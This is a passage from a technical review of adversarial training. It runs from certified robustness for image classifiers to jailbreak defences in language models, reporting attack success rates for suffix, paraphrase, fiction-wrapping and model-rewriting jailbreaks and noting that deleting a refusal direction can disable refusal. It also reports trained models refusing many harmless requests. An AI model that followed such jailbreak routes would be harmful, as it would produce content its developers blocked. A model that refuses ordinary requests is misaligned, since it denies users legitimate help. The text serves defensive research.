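Melis and colleagues varied the weight α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on Tiny ImageNet. As they lowered α, accuracy on clean and attacked pictures rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then fell sharply.

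AD-CERT adds a teacher network trained on attacked pictures. The student learns to match, on attacked pictures, the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the clean versions, while an IBP term keeps the student verifiable. In a test on CIFAR-10 without the IBP term, the student reached 41.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, close to its teacher's 42.48%. A student trained to match the teacher's outputs on clean pictures alone had 81.32% clean accuracy but 0.52% under attack.

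Both explanations of adversarial training can account for the second student's failure. It was never trained on the regions around the training pictures, and it could use fragile features to predict the teacher's answers.

### Certificates from smoothness and noise

For ℓ2 perturbations, a Lipschitz constant gives a much simpler certificate. If a two-class network has score $f(x)$ and Lipschitz constant at most $K$, no perturbation shorter than $|f(x)|/K$ can change the sign of the score. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, this certificate takes a single forward pass.

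It is hard to find a small enough $K$. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but ten layers with a constant of 2 give a $K$ of 1,024, so a score of 1 would certify a radius of only about 0.001. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this in *LipNeXt* by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal during training, so that no layer stretches a vector.

Randomised smoothing works for any network, however large its Lipschitz constant. It replaces the network with a smoothed classifier, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the network's most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that this answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

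$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $p_A$ is the probability of the most frequent answer, $p_B$ that of the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since $p_B$ is at most $1-p_A$, the radius is at least $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With σ = 0.5 and $p_A = 0.9$, this is $0.5\times1.28 = 0.64$.

The worst case for a given $p_A$ is a flat decision boundary. Moving the input a distance $t$ straight towards the boundary lowers the probability of the answer to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-t/\sigma)$, which reaches one half at $t = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

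Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples, and the certificate holds only with high probability. Even if the network gives the same answer on all 100,000 noisy copies, one can conclude only that $p_A \ge 0.99993$ with 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to about 1.9 for σ = 0.5. The certificate is also weak against ℓ∞ changes, since an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 on a CIFAR-10 picture guarantees protection only against ℓ∞ changes of up to about 3/255.

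Adversarial training can enlarge these radii, although in ordinary ReLU networks it leaves the verifier with little it can prove. Salman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, look for the perturbation that most harms the network's *average* output over noisy copies, then train on noisy copies of the perturbed picture. This tends to raise $p_A$ in the same formula, and an increase from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the radius in the example from 0.64 to 0.82. They report higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than earlier methods did.

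### A guarantee for nearby distributions

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, bound the average loss instead of certifying individual pictures. Their attacker can move an input any distance but pays a penalty for doing so. With a squared ℓ2 penalty of strength γ, the loss on an example becomes

$$\varphi_\gamma(x,y) = \max_{x'}\Big[L(\theta,x',y)-\frac\gamma2\|x'-x\|_2^2\Big],$$

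and training minimises its average. Now let an attacker turn the data distribution $P_0$ into any distribution $P$ for which the average of $\tfrac12\|x'-x\|_2^2$ is at most ρ. On each example the attacked loss is at most $\varphi_\gamma$ plus γ times the cost of the move. Averaging over the examples gives

$$\mathbb E_P[L] \le \gamma\rho + \mathbb E_{P_0}[\varphi_\gamma].$$

Sinha and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that uses the training examples in place of $P_0$ and adds an error term, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. The training method minimises this bound. Because the bound holds for whatever weights training produces, it also certifies the finished network.

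To compute the bound, we need the true maximum in $\varphi_\gamma$. Suppose the loss is smooth and its curvature with respect to the input is at most $c$. If γ is greater than $c$, the penalty makes the objective curve downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak that gradient ascent can find. With a smaller γ, gradient ascent may stop at a lower peak, so the computed value is no longer a guaranteed bound.

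This condition limits the guarantee to small perturbations. For a loss with slope 1 and curvature 10, and with γ = 20, the attack moves each input by $1/(20-10) = 0.1$, and $\varphi_\gamma$ exceeds the clean loss by 0.05. With ρ = 0.005, which allows an average move of this size, the bound is $20\times0.005+0.05 = 0.15$ above the clean loss. If the curvature were 1,000, γ would have to exceed 1,000, and the term γρ would add more than 5 to the bound. The bound would then be useless, because guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3.

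ReLU networks don't meet the condition, because their slope can jump, so Sinha and colleagues use smooth activation functions. Their guarantee also allows for large changes to a few inputs. Moving 1% of the inputs by a distance of 1 uses the same budget as moving all of them by 0.1.

### The best certified accuracies

The table compares certified accuracy with accuracy under AutoAttack for ℓ∞ limits on the perturbation. The results for attack-trained networks are from De Palma, who certified only the first 500 images. The other results are from Melis and colleagues, who took the figures for IBP and MTL-IBP from a 2025 benchmark. SortNet uses an architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1, while the others are ReLU networks.

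| Dataset and limit | Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Attack-trained | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | not given | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | not given | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Attack-trained | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | not given | 35.28% |
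| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | not given | 35.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | not given | 40.39% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Attack-trained | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

For perturbations of size 2/255, combining attacks with bounds improved certified accuracy by about nine percentage points over plain IBP, and clean accuracy by almost twelve. At 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly changed, and Kaulen and colleagues found that carefully tuned IBP is still competitive with newer methods. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this size.

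SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39% is 35 points below 75.28%, the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench at the same limit. Part of the difference comes from larger networks and generated training images, since the seven-layer attack-trained network reaches only 41.62% under attack.

The certified figures are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new pictures. Kaulen and colleagues point out that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test set. When they tuned on held-out training pictures instead, every method they compared gave a worse combination of clean and certified accuracy. The certificates for individual test pictures remain valid.

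Networks certified for ℓ2 limits have much higher clean accuracy than those certified for ℓ∞ limits. A LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters, trained with generated images, reached 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at an ℓ2 limit of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. The 108/255 limit includes every ℓ∞ change of up to about 1.9/255, so the 55.8% also holds for that ℓ∞ limit. This is about nine points below AD-CERT's certified accuracy at nearly the same limit, but LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 13 points higher.

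Certified networks can also overfit. Without generated pictures in the training data, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding generated pictures raised the larger network's certified accuracy to 54.9%. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained networks with two billion parameters and certified 41.2% of pictures at 36/255, but only 22.4% at an ℓ2 limit of 1.

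## Do the explanations carry over to language models?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get around the refusal by rewording a request or adding text to it, an attack called a jailbreak. Adversarial training works much as it does for images. An algorithm searches for a prompt that makes the current model comply, and training then makes the model more likely to refuse that prompt.

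Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts. No small ball contains every version of a harmful request. A translation shares almost no tokens with the original, and changing a single word can make the request harmless. A harmful request also has no single correct label, because many different refusals are acceptable. A person or another model has to judge whether a response is harmful.

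Under the covering explanation, training teaches the model to refuse a list of prompts and their close variants. Under the feature explanation, the model learns to recognise harmful requests in general. The model might also just refuse more requests of every kind, which would lower the success rate of all attacks even if it got no better at recognising harmful requests. To rule this out, researchers also measure how many harmless requests the model still answers.

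### Short attacks in training, long attacks in testing

One kind of attack appends a suffix, a string of tokens chosen by a search algorithm to make the model comply. Longer suffixes can be more effective, but training against them takes more compute. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that to resist suffixes of length $M$, it is enough to train on suffixes of length proportional to $\sqrt M$.

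Their theorem concerns a much simpler task, linear regression from examples in the prompt. Each prompt has its own hidden vector $w$ and contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = w\cdot x_i$, followed by a query $x_q$. The model must infer $w$ from the examples to predict $w\cdot x_q$. The attacker appends $M$ further examples and moves each of their inputs by up to ε in ℓ2 norm, but can't change their labels or the query.

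The model is a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, reduced to a single layer with linear attention. Suppose each input consists of $d$ independent values with variance 1. According to Theorem 1, the trained model then predicts

$$\hat y = \frac{a}{N+M}\sum_{i=1}^{N+M} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q), \qquad a = \frac{1}{1+\frac{d+1}{N+M_{\text{train}}}+\frac{\varepsilon^2 d\,M_{\text{train}}^2}{(N+M_{\text{train}})^2}}.$$

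Without an attack, the average of $y_i x_i$ is close to $w$, so the prediction is about $a$ times the right answer. When $M_{\text{train}}$ is much smaller than $N$ but the last term in the denominator still dominates, $a$ shrinks in proportion to $1/M_{\text{train}}^2$. The attacker's effect on the sum grows in proportion to $M_{\text{test}}$, so the shift in the prediction is proportional to $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}^2$. Training on 10 attacked examples and testing on 100 gives the same ratio as training on 20 and testing on 400. Corollary 1 squares this ratio to bound the error under attack:

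$$O(d) + O\Big(\frac{d^2}{N}\Big) + O\Big(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\Big).$$

In this model, robustness comes from responding less to the prompt. With $d = 20$, $N = 100$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 20$, clean training gives $a = 0.83$, while training on 10 attacked examples gives $a = 0.22$. The full bound (Theorem 2) is always more than four times the error of a model that answers zero to everything, so it limits the damage from an attack but doesn't show that the model remains useful. The theorem also assumes training on an upper bound of the adversarial loss, because the loss itself was too hard to analyse.

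Fu and colleagues then trained five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. In every model, the success rate of the attack used in training had a correlation above 0.7 with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. This only weakly supports the square root in particular, since other formulas that rise with test length and fall with training length would also correlate with success. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the success rate of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment.

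The experiments also included two attacks that use no suffix. One wraps the request in fiction, and training on 20-token suffixes cut its success rate on the model Vicuna-7B from 76% to 0%. In the other, a second language model rewrites the request. The same training cut that attack's success rate only from 84% to 42%, and training on 50-token suffixes left it at 55%. Suffix training can thus protect against attacks that use no suffix, but longer suffixes don't keep adding protection against rewritten requests.

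### Other theorems about transformers

Searching for suffixes is slow, so many researchers perturb embeddings instead. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, so PGD can change it gradually. The perturbed embeddings usually match no real token, so it is puzzling that training on them protects against attacks written in text.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study this with the same regression task, after adding a matrix that turns inputs into embeddings. If an attacker can move $M$ of the $N$ examples by up to ρ each, the error is at most

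$$O\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1),$$

where ε is the limit on embedding perturbations in training and the $\sigma_i$ measure how far the embedding matrix stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε lowers the bound if the matrix stays the same, though training may change the matrix too. For a given matrix, a larger ε again makes the trained model respond less to the prompt.

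Real models also got worse at ordinary instructions when trained for robustness. On Mistral-7B, embedding training cut the success of a suffix attack from 74.6% to 7.4%, but it also cut the model's win rate against an older reference model on ordinary instructions from 91.0% to 15.8%. Adding a penalty on uneven stretching, as the bound suggests, raised the win rate to 29.1% and left robustness almost unchanged. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the penalty lowered the win rate from 45.7% to 29.7%. Fu and Wang also varied the weight of the penalty fivefold on two other models and found no clear trend, so there is only weak evidence that the penalty works for the reason the theorem gives.

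A theorem closer to the feature explanation comes from Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*. Here the prompt contains clean examples of two classes, and the attacker perturbs only the query. All tasks have the same class mean μ and covariance Σ, except that each task rotates the inputs differently. Apart from the rotation, the most robust classifier weights the input by

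$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the attacker's limit. As in the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, this reduces reliance on directions of low variance.

Kumano proves that if the transformer has enough layers, adversarial training on $T$ tasks brings its robust error on a new task to within order $1/\sqrt T+1/N$ of the lowest possible. With clean training, the robust error stays above that minimum even with unlimited data, unless the variance is the same in every direction that carries signal. The new task's rotation almost certainly never appeared in training, so memorising tasks can't explain the result. But the tasks differ only in their rotation, and resisting a perturbed query is different from recognising a harmful request.

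Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention to classify pictures from a few examples. On Caltech-256, with classes that hadn't appeared in training, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. Adversarial training also worked on regression prompts in eight-layer nonlinear transformers, which *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) calls surprising because robust regression is a hard problem.

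### Attacks of a kind not used in training

In vision, adversarial training protected against some unseen perturbations but not others. *MixAT* (2025) allows a similar comparison for language models by testing versions of Zephyr-7B trained on adversarial suffixes, persuasive paraphrases of harmful requests, or perturbed embeddings. Other versions underwent latent adversarial training, which perturbs activations deeper inside the model.

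The table gives the success rates of three kinds of attack on 40 harmful requests, so each request is worth 2.5 percentage points. "Any attack" counts a request if at least one of seven methods, including asking directly, succeeded. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. The KL version of latent training keeps the model's ordinary answers close to the original model's, while the SFT version trains on a set of ordinary answers.

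| Trained on | Suffix | Paraphrase | Rewriting by another model | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Suffixes | 0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Paraphrases | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Embeddings | 12.5% | 25.0% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Activations, KL | 45.0% | 62.5% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
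| Activations, SFT | 20.0% | 30.0% | 27.5% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| Paraphrases with perturbed embeddings | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

The model trained on suffixes resisted most rewritten requests, but it also refused two thirds of the harmless ones, so it may have just become quicker to refuse. The model trained on paraphrases gives better evidence that a model can learn to recognize harmful requests in general. It still answered 94% of harmless requests, and suffix attacks succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 85% before. But on the larger Qwen2.5-32B, suffix attacks succeeded 80% of the time after training on paraphrases, compared with 70% before.

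Perturbing the embeddings of paraphrased requests worked much better than paraphrasing or perturbation alone. On Zephyr-7B, it also left the model answering more harmless requests than embedding training did. On Qwen2.5-32B, it cut the rate at which any attack succeeded from 100% to 7.5%, but the model answered only 47.2% of harmless requests.

Latent adversarial training should in principle protect against attacks that nobody has written down, because different prompts may produce similar activations. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) tested the idea on hidden triggers and new attacks. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reported better resistance to jailbreaks in Llama 2 with minimal side effects. Results on Zephyr are less encouraging. One version still answered harmless requests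 but had little robustness, and the other did the reverse. The method may also be hard to tune. At least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests to a publicly released Llama3-8B version, but *MixAT* retrained the model with the public code and measured 67.5%.

### Covering natural requests

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods search well around each training prompt but cover too little of natural language. They start from a harmful response and use a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to generate prompts that might have led to it. They then train on the most effective of these prompts, with perturbed embeddings.

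The table gives success rates on Llama3-8B for 100 harmful requests from a different collection than the training requests. The harmless-request figures can't be compared with those in the previous table, because even the original model scored only 66% here.

| Trained on | Suffix | Random alterations | Generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
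| Embeddings | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Activations | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Generated prompts with perturbed embeddings | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Models trained on perturbed embeddings or activations resisted strange-looking attacks but usually complied with natural-looking prompts. A model that had learned to recognise harmful requests in general shouldn't fail this way. Models trained only on generated prompts had the opposite weakness. Combining the two methods worked best, but the training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the strongest attack in the test, so this attack was new only to the other models.

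Training on 16 generated prompts per harmful behaviour instead of 1 lowered the success rate of generated attacks from 54% to 22%. This favours a covering explanation, in which training has to cover the kinds of prompt people might write rather than a ball around each prompt. But the choice of prompts mattered more than their number. At equal compliance with harmless requests, the model resisted 78% of attacks after training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, 46% after training on a single effective prompt per behaviour, and 39% after training on the 16 least effective.

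Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference between the average robust loss on the generator's distribution and that on the distribution of real prompts. If the loss always lies between $-B$ and $B$, and the two distributions differ by at most κ on average (in total variation), the difference in loss is at most $2B\kappa$. With $B = 1$ and κ = 0.05, it is at most 0.1. Hu and colleagues don't measure κ, so the bound can't be calculated for these models.

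Measurements inside a model give some support to the feature explanation. Earlier work found that language models encode refusal mainly along a single direction in their activations, and that deleting this direction can disable refusal. Abbas and Petrova (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that latent training changed how Llama 2 7B represents refusal, making the representation more concentrated. The trained model was more robust to deletion of directions taken from other models, but more vulnerable to deletion of its own direction.

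### Does adversarial training only treat symptoms?

Some critics argue that adversarial training makes a model rely less on particular features but doesn't correct whatever made it learn the wrong ones. They add that the method needs a description of what the attacker may do, and nobody has one for an attacker more capable than the designers. It also needs trustworthy labels. For images, researchers assume that a slightly changed picture keeps its label, but this assumption fails for inputs far from any labelled example. Asking people to label such inputs is slow, and people can also be fooled.

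The best reply to the objection about labels is that we can prevent harmful output by judging responses, without labeling every prompt. Hu and colleagues define safety this way, so a model fails if it produces harmful text, whatever the prompt. Judging a response is often easier than deciding what an unusual prompt means. The approach works less well when harm is hard to see, as with a subtle flaw in a long program. It also doesn't settle which harmless requests the model should answer, and current methods often get this wrong, as the refusal rates above show.

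Their generator also partly addresses the objection about attackers, because it finds prompts that lead to harmful responses without needing a list of attack strategies. But it favours natural prompts, and attackers can use unnatural ones. Random alterations succeeded on 88% of requests against the model trained only on generated prompts. Adding embedding perturbations to stop them brings back an assumption about what the attacker can do.

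An experiment on images challenges the claim that adversarial training treats only symptoms. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that small perturbations designed to fool adversarially trained networks also changed what people saw, while random perturbations of the same size did not. The networks had evidently learned to use some of the same features as people. But the result supports the worry about labels, because an attacker could use such a network to find inputs that mislead human judges.
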